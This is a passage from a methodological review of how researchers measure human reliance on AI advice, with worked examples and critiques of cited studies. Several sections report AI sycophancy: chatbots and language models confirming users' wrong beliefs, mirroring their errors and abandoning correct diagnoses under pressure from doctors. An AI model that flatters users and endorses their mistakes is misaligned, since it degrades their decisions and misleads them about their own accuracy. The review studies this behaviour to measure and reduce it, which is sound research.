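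Casolin and colleagues did not find the same benefit when 274 people identified birds in photographs. With the AI's verdict alone, RAIR was 41% and RSR 89%. With the important parts of the image highlighted, they were 33% and 84%. When people also saw similar images from the training data, with or without highlighting, RAIR was 49% to 50% but RSR only 73% to 79%. The example images appear to have made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Together, the two experiments provide little support for the idea that explanations make people better judges of advice.

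### When the person and the AI give different wrong answers

When a question has more than two options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people judged whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. A participant might first answer "cold" and the AI "influenza" when the patient has dengue. This case counts in the denominator of the switch fraction, but not in that of RAIR, which requires correct advice, or of RSR as Schemmer and colleagues define it, which requires a correct first judgment.

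Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, include such cases in relative self-reliance. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, each with five options, and advice from GPT-4o that was right or wrong at random. If someone's first answer was wrong and the AI suggested a different wrong one, switching to the AI's answer counted as over-reliance and not switching counted as good self-reliance. They reason that switching would not have improved the answer, and that people learn more by working on the question themselves.

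This changes the meaning of the ratio. Only 36% of first answers were right. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the four wrong options, about 57% of the cases in their relative self-reliance would have started from a wrong answer, so a person could count as a success by keeping a wrong answer. The ratio still measures how well people avoid adopting bad advice, but their value of 0.44 for plain advice is not comparable with the 0.72 in the hotel review experiment.

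A change to a third option causes a smaller mismatch. Someone who starts with the right answer, hears a wrong one and settles on a different wrong one has the pattern 100. Schemmer and colleagues' formula counts this against self-reliance, whereas Bo and colleagues' definition counts it in favour because the person did not follow the AI's advice.

When a task has more than two possible answers, the safest approach is to keep RAIR and RSR in their original form and separately report how often people switch to the AI's answer when their initial answer and the AI's are both wrong but different. Researchers should also calculate switch fraction directly from the answers in these tasks, because the formula based on outcome patterns holds only for yes-or-no questions.

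### One ratio for good and bad reliance

Bo and colleagues also combine the two ratios into the appropriate reliance ratio. It is the rate at which people follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice, or RAIR / (1 − RSR). A value of 1 means people follow both equally often. For Advisor A, the ratio is 0.60/0.30, or 2.0.

They used it to compare plain advice with three alternatives: a disclaimer reminding people to check the answer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and an argument that leaves out the answer. On the logic questions, the combined ratio was 1.17 for plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). The other two alternatives raised relative self-reliance but did not significantly change the combined ratio. The disclaimer result is fragile because a standard correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017.

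The combined ratio does not show how much people rely on the AI. A RAIR of 0.20 and an RSR of 0.90 also give 2.0. With Advisor A, people with these values would reach a final accuracy of only 64.5%, because they would reject 240 of the 300 corrections. The ratio is also undefined when nobody switches to wrong advice. It is a useful summary alongside RAIR and RSR but a poor replacement for them.

In a second task, people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Bo and colleagues treated advice as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, so even inaccurate advice could be worth following. They left out advice so close to the first estimate that people would probably see it as agreement, using a margin of about 10%. They then had to decide how far a person must move towards the advice before the move counts as following it, and they tried three thresholds.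 The results for plain advice were:

| Movement that counts as following | RAIR | RSR | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of the distance to the advice | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.07 |
| More than 50% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| More than 99% | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.45 |

All three rows describe the same people making the same estimates, but they look gullible with the loosest threshold and fairly stubborn with the strictest. Anyone who uses these measures for numerical estimates should choose the threshold before seeing the data and also report the results for the other thresholds.

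### Odds ratios in the dominance view

Cabitza and colleagues measure the same behaviour with odds ratios. As Casolin and colleagues write it out, the ratio for *automation bias* compares how often people give in to wrong contradictions (100) with how often they resist them (101). With N for the total number of decisions, it is:

[100 / (N − 100)] × [(N − 101) / 101]

Here 100 and 101 are the numbers of decisions with those patterns. For Advisor A they are 45 and 105, so the ratio is 45/955 × 895/105, or 0.40. The matching ratio for rejected corrections replaces 100 with 010 and 101 with 011, which gives 120/880 × 820/180, or 0.62. Campagner and colleagues use both formulas and call the second one *self-anchoring bias*. Lower values are better for both ratios, unlike RAIR and RSR, where higher values are better.

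Campagner and colleagues state that automation bias, measured as an odds ratio, is 0 when RSR is 1 and 1 when RSR is 0. The first claim is correct, but the second is wrong, because the ratio is 1 when RSR is 0.5. If people resisted 75 of Advisor A's 150 wrong contradictions and gave in to the other 75, RSR would be 0.5 and the ratio would be 75/925 × 925/75 = 1. The ratio grows without limit as the number of resisted contradictions falls towards zero. If people gave in to all 150, RSR would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero. Casolin and colleagues correctly state that an RSR below 0.5 corresponds to an odds ratio above 1.

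A ratio of 1 means that people give in to half of the AI's wrong contradictions, but a reader who relies on the mistaken statement would think they give in to all of them. Campagner and colleagues see no meaningful sign of automation bias at or below 1, which is a lenient benchmark even when the ratio is read correctly. In their study of heart tracings the ratio was 0.30, which implies that clinicians abandoned a right diagnosis in roughly a quarter of the cases where the AI contradicted it. In their knee scan study the self-anchoring ratio was 6.94, which implies that radiologists accepted only about one correction in seven or eight.

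The odds ratio also depends on decisions that don't involve wrong contradictions. Suppose people again give in to 45 and resist 105. The ratio is 0.40 if N is 1,000, 0.43 if N is 10,000, and 0.18 if the study consists only of those 150 decisions. RSR is 0.70 in all three cases. Casolin and colleagues write that the two kinds of measure produce identical plots on suitable scales, but this is only approximately true, and only when N is much larger than the counts.

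Campagner and colleagues prefer the odds ratio partly because it uses all N decisions, which they expect to reduce uncertainty. But the extra decisions contain no information about how people respond to wrong contradictions. In the example, the standard error on a logarithmic scale is 0.19 for the odds ratio and 0.18 for the simple odds of giving in, 45/105, so the larger N does not improve precision. Casolin and colleagues chose RAIR and RSR for their own analysis because these measures are easier to calculate and interpret, and that seems the better choice.

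### People with few or no qualifying cases

Researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR as a *pooled* ratio, which adds up everyone's decisions before dividing, or as a *per-person* ratio, which divides for each person and then averages the results. Casolin and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people and two cases. Person A makes one wrong first judgment and rejects the AI's correction, and Person B makes one and accepts it. RAIR is 0.5 by either method. If Person B is instead wrong on both cases and accepts both corrections, the per-person average is still 0.5, but the pooled ratio rises to 2/3 because Person B supplies two of the three qualifying cases.

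Casolin and colleagues describe this as a bias in which less accurate people push RAIR up. That happens only if those people are also more willing to accept corrections, as Person B is. If they were less willing, they would push it down. The pooled ratio is the share of corrections that people accepted, which is what a hospital would want to know about last year's scans. The per-person ratio describes how the average participant behaves, which suits experiments that compare groups.

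Schemmer and colleagues' formula sums over cases without grouping them by participant. But their statistical tests require one score for each participant, so the percentages they report are probably averages of participants' scores.

Per-person ratios are undefined when someone has no qualifying cases. For example, a participant whose first judgment is never wrong when the AI is right has a RAIR of 0/0. Casolin and colleagues score this as 50%, reasoning that it represents neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. If 90% of people average an RSR of 0.88 and the other 10% have no qualifying cases, scoring those people at 0.5 lowers the group's average to 0.84. This scoring can also create a difference between two groups that respond to advice in the same way, if one group has more people without qualifying cases. Leaving these people out of the average and reporting how many there were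 is more transparent.

A score based on one or two qualifying cases is almost as uninformative as no score. Someone who made 20 decisions with Advisor A would expect only three cases in which the advisor wrongly contradicted them, so their RSR could only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If everyone had the same 70% chance of resisting the wrong advice each time, about a third of people would score 1 and about one in 37 would score 0. A ranking of employees by these scores would therefore mostly reflect chance.

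Casolin and colleagues gave each person 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong on five. People's initial answers were right about 60% of the time, so the AI would have wrongly contradicted about three of each person's correct answers. With so few cases, chance alone would give individual relative self-reliance scores a standard deviation of about 18 points among people who saw no explanation. The actual standard deviation was 24 points, so more than half of the variance between people may be noise.

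He and colleagues had even fewer cases. They calculated each person's ratios from sets of six questions, and the AI gave wrong advice on only two. The standard deviation of RSR in their groups was between 0.43 and 0.48. The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 can't be much above 0.5, so nearly everyone must have scored either 0 or 1.

This noise may explain one of their more surprising findings. They classed people as overestimators or underestimators of their own score on the first six questions. Some then took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes before answering six more questions. Among them, the underestimators' average RSR fell from 0.72 to 0.30, and the overestimators' rose from 0.29 to 0.52. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made the underestimators feel superior to the AI. But people who happened to do well on the first set were more likely to be classed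 as underestimators, and people who happened to do badly as overestimators, so both groups would drift back towards the average on the second set even without a tutorial. Comparing them with people who were sorted in the same way but had no tutorial would separate the two explanations.

A regression model that predicts each decision and accounts separately for differences between people and between cases avoids most of these problems. It doesn't require a ratio for each person, so each person contributes one observation per qualifying case, or none if they have no qualifying cases.

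### Uncertainty from people and from cases

The usual margin of error for a proportion treats every decision as independent. For Advisor A's RSR of 0.70, from 150 wrong contradictions, it gives a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.77. That interval is too narrow if the same people make many decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike, or if many people judge the same case, because some wrong advice is more convincing than others.

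The second problem can be much larger than the first. Suppose the 1,000 decisions came from 50 people who each judged the same 20 cases. Advisor A would be wrong on five of those cases, and all 150 wrong contradictions would come from them. Suppose 30 people started with the right answer on each of the five, and 29, 28, 26, 14 and 8 of them resisted the advice. The total is still 105, so RSR is still 0.70, but dropping the last case would raise it to 0.81 and dropping the first would lower it to 0.63. If the five cases are treated as a sample of all the cases on which the AI might fail, the standard error is about 14 points instead of 4.

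Bootstrapping takes both sources of variation into account. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw people at random from the study, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample has as many people as the original.
2. Draw cases in the same way.
3. Collect the decisions that the drawn people made on the drawn cases. If a person comes up twice and a case three times, that decision counts six times.
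4. Calculate RAIR and RSR from these decisions.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Some samples may contain no qualifying cases. If this happens more than rarely, the study has too few qualifying cases to support an interval.

Campagner and colleagues use a version of the bootstrap that adjusts the interval when the results are lopsided, as they often are for ratios close to 0 or 1. They regard two results as different only if their 95% intervals do not overlap. This test is strict, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the results is statistically significant. A better method is to calculate the difference between the two conditions in every bootstrap sample and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero. If the same people or cases appear in both conditions, each sample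 should use the same draw of them for both.

No method of analysis can make up for a very small set of cases. Every participant in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered the same two logic questions, so their finding about disclaimers may be specific to those questions. Bootstrapping over two questions would not show how much results vary across other questions.

Planning should therefore start with the number of qualifying cases. Estimating an RSR of about 0.70 to within five points takes roughly 320 wrong contradictions, even if all decisions are independent. With Advisor A, 15% of decisions are wrong contradictions, so the study would need about 2,150 decisions. Adding people would reduce the error only up to a point. In the example with 20 shared cases, doubling the number of people would leave the 14-point error almost unchanged, whereas doubling the number of cases would reduce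 it to about 10 points.

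## What these measures leave out when the AI confirms a wrong judgment

Advisor A agrees with the first judgment in 550 of its 1,000 cases, and in 100 of those the judgment is wrong. None of the 550 cases counts towards switch fraction, RAIR or RSR. Leaving them out makes sense when the aim is to describe what one person did in one case. But it is a problem when researchers compare AIs, because an AI that agrees too readily can make decisions much worse while these scores hardly change.

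### The arguments for leaving confirmations out

Schemmer and colleagues leave confirmations out mainly because nobody can tell whether a person who agreed with the AI throughout was relying on it. Their second reason is that when a person and the AI first agree on a wrong answer and the person then finds the right one, they regard this as collaboration rather than reliance. They accept that such cases affect how well the person and the AI perform together, but consider them beyond the scope of their work.

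He and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that these cases "do not clearly signal reliance on the system". They restrict their measures to disagreements because they want to know how people handle advice that differs from their own view. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, exclude these cases by defining reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. In their framework, the person picks one of the two recommendations, so when the two are identical, the choice affects neither the answer nor the payoff.

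Guo and colleagues' argument holds if people can only choose between the two recommendations, but people can also think again. In the trivia tournaments of Gor and colleagues, the team or one of its AI teammates had the right answer 81.2% of the time. Final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than teams could have achieved by only picking from those existing answers. When a person and the AI both get a yes-or-no question wrong, the person can reach the right answer only by thinking again.

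A doctor's response after the AI endorses a mistake could be called "reliance" or "collaboration." Under either name, a doctor who spots the mistake has avoided harm, and one who misses it has made an error that should be counted.

### One case and many cases

Schemmer and colleagues are right that a single unchanged answer doesn't show why the person kept it. The same is partly true of changed answers. Suppose someone judges a hotel review genuine, the AI calls it fake, and the person switches to fake. They might have switched on a second reading without the AI's advice, and with only two options, any change would match the AI's answer. RAIR still counts the switch as an accepted correction.

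Researchers deal with this uncertainty by comparing groups. In the hotel review experiment, the group that saw the highlighted words accepted more corrections, although nobody knows which participants the words persuaded. Confirmations can be studied the same way. Suppose people keep 95 of 100 wrong answers after an AI agrees with them, and 80 of 100 after reconsidering without an AI. The AI's agreement would then have kept about 15 wrong answers in place, although nobody could identify them individually.

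Some evidence suggests that confirmation affects people even when their answers stay the same. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people each diagnose eight invented patients, choosing from three options. Participants answered and rated their confidence before and after hearing a spoken AI recommendation. The researchers scripted the advice to confirm each person's choice in half the cases and contradict it in the other half. People changed their diagnosis after 45.7% of contradictions and 1.2% of confirmations. On a seven-point scale, their confidence rose by 0.96 after a confirmation and fell by 0.09 after a contradiction.

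The experiment can't show whether confirmation stopped people from correcting their errors. It had no group that reconsidered without advice, so we don't know how many of the confirmed diagnoses people would otherwise have changed. The researchers also didn't score the diagnoses for correctness, so we can't tell which confirmed diagnoses were wrong.

Feeling more confident after a confirmation can be reasonable. In the running example, first judgments are right 60% of the time, but those that Advisor A confirms are right 82% of the time (450 of 550). Agreement from an AI that leans towards the user's answer is much weaker evidence, but users who don't know about the leaning may find it just as reassuring.

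Gor and colleagues found that confirmation can also affect how people respond to a correction. When one of a team's two AI teammates agreed with its wrong answer, teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. However, a wrong answer that both a team and an AI choose is probably a tempting one, so teams might have kept it even without the AI's agreement. The researchers didn't randomly assign which answers the AIs confirmed, so the data can't show whether confirmation caused the difference.

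### Two advisors with the same scores

Advisor B, the second invented AI, tends to agree with the first judgment. It advises the same people on the same 1,000 cases, so 600 first judgments are right and 400 are wrong. B corrects 100 of the 400 wrong judgments and confirms the other 300. It contradicts 30 of the 600 right ones. When B disagrees, people respond as they did to A, accepting 60 of the 100 corrections and resisting 21 of the 30 wrong contradictions. Again, nobody changes an answer that the AI has confirmed.

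| Pattern | What happens | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both are wrong and the person keeps the answer | 100 | 300 |
| 001 | Both are wrong and the person ends up right | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | The person rejects a correction | 120 | 40 |
| 011 | The person accepts a correction | 180 | 60 |
| 100 | The person gives in to a wrong contradiction | 45 | 9 |
| 101 | The person resists a wrong contradiction | 105 | 21 |
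| 110 | Both are right and the person ends up wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | Both are right and the person keeps the answer | 450 | 570 |

The measures that depend on disagreements barely register the change:

| Measure | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 180/300 = 0.60 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| RSR | 105/150 = 0.70 | 21/30 = 0.70 |
| Switch fraction | 225/450 = 0.50 | 69/130 = 0.53 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 285/450 = 0.63 | 81/130 = 0.62 |
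| Odds ratio for automation bias | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Odds ratio for self-anchoring bias | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Final accuracy | 73.5% | 65.1% |

People gain 13.5 points of accuracy from Advisor A and 5.1 from Advisor B. RAIR and RSR correctly show that people respond equally well to both AIs when the advice disagrees with their own judgment, but a reader who saw only these measures might wrongly conclude that the two AIs are equally useful.

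The 84 lost decisions come from advice that B didn't give. B leaves out 200 corrections that A would have made, and since people accept 60% of corrections, they make 120 fewer right decisions. B also leaves out 120 cases where A would have wrongly contradicted people. They would have given in to 30% of those, so this prevents 36 wrong decisions.

This loss occurs even if B persuades no one. The example assumes that people keep any answer the AI doesn't dispute. If some would have caught their own mistakes without a confirmation, B would do further damage, because it produces three times as many false confirmations as A.

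The cause is a selection problem. RAIR describes what people do after the AI has corrected them, so the AI's advice determines which errors count. Of the 400 wrong first judgments, 300 enter the denominator of RAIR with Advisor A but only 100 with Advisor B. The other 300 are excluded because B agreed with them.

If people accepted every correction and resisted every wrong contradiction, RAIR and RSR would both be 1 with either A or B, but people would be right in 90% of cases with A and 70% with B. The fallible people who use A are right in 73.5% of cases, so they still do better than flawless users of B.

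A sycophantic AI could even raise RAIR. Suppose that 100 of the 300 errors A corrects are obvious once somebody points them out, and the other 200 are subtle. People accept 90 corrections from each group, so RAIR is still 0.60. If B corrected only the 100 obvious errors, its RAIR would be 0.90, but final accuracy would be 68.1%, well below A's.

This pattern is plausible for real models. Lopez and colleagues found that 20 of the 21 configurations they tested gave in more often when a doctor argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis than when the doctor argued for a weak one. An AI like this would keep correcting blatant errors but not plausible ones. It is a reasonable guess that people accept corrections of blatant errors more readily than corrections of plausible ones.

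Two of the older measures change with B, but they are easy to misread. The agreement fraction rises from 0.775 to 0.939, which looks like growing trust in the AI but happens because B's advice matches people's first judgments more often. The traditional over-reliance rate rises from 58% to 94%, although people switched to B's wrong answer only nine times, compared with 45 times for A. Measures based on all 400 wrong first judgments would show the difference between A and B without making people look more gullible.

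Frequent agreement also makes the standard measures less precise. If the decisions are independent, the 95% margin of error for RSR is about 7 points with A and about 16 points with B, where RSR depends on 30 cases. Estimating RSR to within five points with B would take nearly 11,000 decisions, five times as many as with A.

If an AI agrees with everything the user thinks, RAIR and RSR both become 0/0. Casolin and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen to a single participant, but consider the chance of it happening across a whole study negligible. That is right for an AI that classifies bird photographs without knowing what the participant thinks, but it is certain to happen with an AI that always adopts the user's view. Their rule of scoring such participants at 50% would then give that AI's users the same RAIR and RSR as people who decide by tossing a coin.

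Leaving out confirmations did little harm in the experiments that popularised these measures, because the advice didn't depend on what people thought. Schemmer and colleagues and He and colleagues both fixed in advance how often the AI would be wrong. When two groups receive the same advice, a difference in RAIR or RSR mostly reflects the people. The omission matters more when researchers compare different AIs, or when the AI knows the person's first judgment. Even if neither of two AIs knows that judgment, one may confirm more wrong judgments because it tends to make the same mistakes as people.

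An AI that agrees more often can sometimes be better for accuracy. At the acceptance rates in the example, disagreements raise accuracy only if more than a third of them are corrections. When an expert works with a weak AI, the share might be lower. In the hotel review experiment, people who saw only the AI's verdict lost 1.6 points of accuracy on average, so an AI that always agreed with them would have done less harm.

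### Errors that pass from the user to the AI and back

The selection problem matters only if real AIs adjust their advice to the first judgment. The survival experiment by Koyuturk and colleagues tests this in conversations between GPT-4o and 60 people with little chatbot experience. The researchers scored the top six items in each ranking from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched an expert's ranking, giving more weight to the highest places. They didn't give GPT-4o the expert ranking.

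People whose first rankings scored 0.1 lower received advice that scored about 0.05 lower. On average, 2.2 of the six items in people's first rankings were not among the expert's choices, and the AI recommended more of these wrong items to people who had chosen more of them. The more of a person's errors the AI repeated, the lower their final ranking scored, with a difference of about 0.09 between repeating none and repeating all. Overall overlap between the person's first ranking and the AI's had no significant effect on the final score, so the damage seems to come from shared errors in particular.

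Koyuturk and colleagues interpret this as the AI mirroring the user, but some survival scenarios may be harder than others and mislead both people and GPT-4o, which could account for part of the result. Their analysis of advice quality, as they describe it, doesn't adjust for the scenario, and they report no blind rankings from GPT-4o for comparison. Their finding that repeated errors went with lower-quality advice is also partly true by definition, because a list with more wrong items scores lower.

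They also tried to reduce the problem through training. Everyone watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy. Then 28 people learned general prompting techniques, while 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence. The special training didn't significantly reduce the share of errors that the AI repeated. It did make the AI less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had (an odds ratio of 0.26). This result may overstate the benefit, because the specially trained group started out higher on a related measure, how similarly the user and the AI ordered their shared wrong items, and so had more room to fall.

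### A chatbot that agrees and one that corrects

An experiment that varies the AI's agreeableness gives stronger evidence. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two prediction models, one for people's income and one for wine quality, each with four planted errors. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one task and a less sycophantic one for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes per task. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1.

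A separate AI model read each message, compared it with the solutions and listed the student's misconceptions. Both chatbots received this list, but only the sycophantic one had instructions to agree with the student. On 80 test questions containing a misconception, an AI judge rated the sycophantic chatbot more accurate 23% of the time and the other chatbot more accurate 68% of the time. On open questions without a misconception, the two chatbots' accuracy did not differ significantly.

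Before using each chatbot, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the model and rated 12 statements about it from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Two of the researchers then divided each session into stretches of work and classified each stretch. The researchers calculated RAIR and RSR from these classifications, not from the students' first judgments. They counted a stretch as over-reliance when a student asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed the misconception, and the student then did something inappropriate, such as applying the wrong code. Ignoring a harmful confirmation counted as appropriate self-reliance.

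| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot | Less sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Repair achieved (0% = no better than the faulty model, 100% = all planted errors fixed) | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Interactions classed as over-reliance | 47.4% | 3% |
| Change in confidence in wrong beliefs | No significant improvement | Significant improvement |

The students asked both chatbots questions based on misconceptions about equally often and relied on their answers to a similar extent overall. A measure of how often people follow the AI would therefore have shown little difference between the chatbots, as switch fraction does with Advisors A and B. Bo and colleagues found where the sessions had gone wrong only by counting the confirmations.

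The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and only seven of the 24 described a difference related to agreeableness. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions.

The gap between the chatbots is probably larger than it would be between two ordinary products. The researchers had told one chatbot to be sycophantic and given the other a list of the student's mistakes drawn from the solutions, which few real advisors have. One of the two coders had also designed the study and run the sessions, and so knew how the students had behaved. That matters less for the repair scores, which didn't depend on anyone's judgment.

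The comparison also combines two kinds of harm. The sycophantic chatbot didn't correct students' errors, and it may have made students more attached to them. Because the other chatbot usually corrected those errors, the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from each. A third group working without a chatbot would have helped to separate the two.

### When a doctor's first diagnosis changes the second opinion

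Two clinical studies described above show the same tendency. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a customised version of GPT-4 listed all of the doctor's recommended next steps in 52% of the sampled consultations when it had seen them, and in 24% when it hadn't. Lopez and colleagues later ran that trial's material through GPT-4o with and without the doctor's reasoning. Including the reasoning raised the share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the doctor's diagnoses from 8.3% to 79.4%.

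An AI that copies the doctor's diagnosis does harm only when that diagnosis is wrong, and doctors in the trial who consulted the AI second still improved from 75% to 82%. But when Lopez and colleagues gave models a doctor's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, 14 of the 21 configurations became significantly less likely to include it. Corrections are lost in the same way in the Advisor B example, where the AI would have corrected the doctor if it had answered first.

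The models also repeated recommended next steps that clinicians had said might plausibly lead to a patient's death. In at least one of 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%.

How the doctor presents a diagnosis can change how often the AI yields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 42.9% of runs when the doctor gave reasons for a wrong one, and in 73.9% when the doctor only asserted it. Other models, including GPT-5 without reasoning, yielded more often when the doctor gave reasons. Most studies of reliance record only the person's answer, so passing it to the AI without reasons could make some models more sycophantic than they would be in a real conversation. In a separate test, adding a statement that the doctor was unsure restored the accuracy that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost to misleading reasoning. Two studies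 of the same model could therefore report very different numbers of false confirmations because their prompts differed by one sentence.

A model that resists users' wrong judgments can also resist their valid corrections. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis every time a doctor argued for the right one, but it gave up right diagnoses almost as readily. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely gave up a right diagnosis, but it accepted the doctor's valid correction only about 27% of the time. GPT-5 would behave more like Advisor A, and more of its users' errors would count in the denominator of RAIR.

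Newer models seem to be swayed less by a wrong judgment, at least in these diagnostic tests. The experiments by Koyuturk, Bo and Everett and their colleagues all used versions of GPT-4. Lopez and colleagues included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, and the seven configurations that misleading reasoning didn't significantly harm were mostly newer models with large reasoning budgets. But the GPT-5.4-mini test by Naveed and Fain is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone. The companies that make these models have since released newer ones, which none of these studies tested. Lopez and colleagues also simulated the doctors, so their results show how the advice changes but not how many wrong diagnoses a real doctor would keep because of it.

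## Measures that count confirmations

Researchers can use the same records that give them RAIR and RSR to count the errors that an AI confirms. None of the eight measures that Raees and Papangelis found most common counts these errors separately. Accuracy and the agreement fraction combine them with all other cases, and the traditional over-reliance rate combines them with cases in which AI advice led someone to abandon a right answer.

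The table below applies five other measures to the invented advisors. Campagner and colleagues published one of them, the error rate in agreement. The other four are simple arithmetic on the outcome table. The formulas are for yes-or-no questions.

| Measure | Patterns | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong first judgments that the AI confirms | (000 + 001) / (000 + 001 + 010 + 011) | 100/400 = 25% | 300/400 = 75% |
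| Error rate in agreement | (000 + 100) / (000 + 011 + 100 + 111) | 145/775 = 18.7% | 309/939 = 32.9% |
| Correction rate | (001 + 011) / (000 + 001 + 010 + 011) | 180/400 = 45% | 60/400 = 15% |
| Error-introduction rate | (100 + 110) / (100 + 101 + 110 + 111) | 45/600 = 7.5% | 9/600 = 1.5% |
| Net change in accuracy | (001 + 011 − 100 − 110) / all | +13.5 points | +5.1 points |

### How often the AI confirms a mistake

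The share of wrong first judgments that the AI confirms describes the AI's advice and doesn't depend on how people respond to it. When a question has more than two options, the AI confirms a wrong judgment only if it gives the same wrong answer as the person.

An AI that contradicted everybody would never confirm a wrong judgment, so researchers should also report how many right first judgments an AI confirms. A confirms 75% of them and B confirms 95%. A is three times as likely to confirm a right judgment as a wrong one, while B is about 1.3 times as likely. Of the judgments A confirms, 82% are right, compared with 66% for B.

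The error rate in agreement is the share of wrong decisions among final decisions that match the AI's advice. It goes up with B, as it should, but like the over-reliance rate, it mixes errors that people already had with errors they switched to. It also leaves out the corrections that people rejected, because those decisions don't match the advice.

A high error rate in agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless. Among the four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the rate was highest for heart tracings, at 27%. The doctors' first diagnoses were right 56% of the time and the AI was right 70%. If their errors had been unrelated and nobody had changed a diagnosis, 25% of the agreements would still have been wrong.

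### Correction rate and error-introduction rate

The *correction rate* is the share of all wrong first judgments that end as right final decisions. The *error-introduction rate* is the share of all right first judgments that end as wrong final decisions. Neither denominator depends on the AI's advice, so an AI can't raise its correction rate by agreeing with wrong first judgments instead of correcting them.

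Both rates require only the first judgment, the final decision and the right answer. Researchers can therefore calculate them when the AI never commits to an answer or agrees with everything, cases in which RAIR and RSR are undefined. They are also more precise than RAIR and RSR when disagreements are rare. If decisions are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for B's RAIR, which uses only 100 corrections, and about 3.5 points for its correction rate, which uses all 400 wrong first judgments.

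In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments, AI advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where their first guess was right. This is close to an error-introduction rate, but it counts only switches to the AI's wrong answer. The figure rose above 10% when the AI teammates gave the same wrong answer.

The correction rate can be split into a part that depends on the AI's corrections and a part that doesn't:

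correction rate = (share of errors the AI corrects × RAIR) + (share it does not correct × share of those that people fix anyway)

In the running example, nobody fixes an error without the AI's help, so the last part is zero. A's correction rate is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, and B's is 0.25 × 0.60, or 15%. If people fixed 10% of the errors that the AI confirmed, the rates would be 47.5% and 22.5%.

The error-introduction rate splits in the same way:

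error-introduction rate = (share of right judgments the AI contradicts × (1 − RSR)) + (share it confirms × share of those that people abandon anyway)

This gives 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% for A and 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% for B. For questions with several options, each formula describes the AI's share in terms of right and wrong advice, and the remaining cases can include ones where the AI and the person are both wrong but give different answers.

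An organisation can split the correction rate to see where to look for improvement. Suppose a hospital uses Advisor B and wants to raise its correction rate of 15%. Training that lifted RAIR from 0.60 to 0.80 would raise the rate to 20%. Replacing B with an AI that corrects as many errors as A would raise it to 45% without training. Looking only at RAIR would lead the hospital towards training.

Like RAIR, the two rates don't show whether the AI caused the changes.

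### From the two rates to final accuracy

The net change in accuracy follows directly from the two rates:

net change = (share of first judgments that are wrong × correction rate) − (share that are right × error-introduction rate)

For A this is 0.40 × 0.45 − 0.60 × 0.075, or +13.5 points. For B it is 0.40 × 0.15 − 0.60 × 0.015, or +5.1 points. The formula involves no assumptions about behaviour, because it is only the share of decisions that changed from wrong to right minus the share that changed from right to wrong.

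An advisor with the same two rates can help one group of people and harm another. If first judgments were right 90% of the time instead of 60%, people would have far fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. A would then lower accuracy by 2.3 points, and B would raise it by 0.2. At these rates, A is the better advisor only for people whose first judgments are right less than 83% of the time. A real advisor's rates would probably vary with the user's skill, so researchers should measure them separately for novices and experts.

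Dividing 1 by the net change gives the number of decisions needed to avoid one error, about 7 with A and 20 with B. Campagner and colleagues report a similar figure, the "number needed of decisions", which they give as 19 for knee scans. But in *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini report an accuracy gain of 0.97 percentage points in the same study, which means one error avoided in about 103 decisions.

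The figure of 19 comes from a formula designed for clinical trials, which starts by dividing the gain by a standard deviation. Campagner and colleagues use the standard deviation of the radiologists' error rates. The radiologists were about equally accurate, so this standard deviation is small, and dividing a one-point gain by it makes the AI seem about five times as useful as it was.

When people see the advice from the start, they make no first judgment, so neither rate can be calculated. For this case, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate final accuracy as the share of decisions in which people follow right advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice. If an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions, following it every time gives 70% accuracy and overriding it every time gives 30%. Someone who follows it seven times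 could be 40% to 100% accurate, depending on how many of those seven answers are right.

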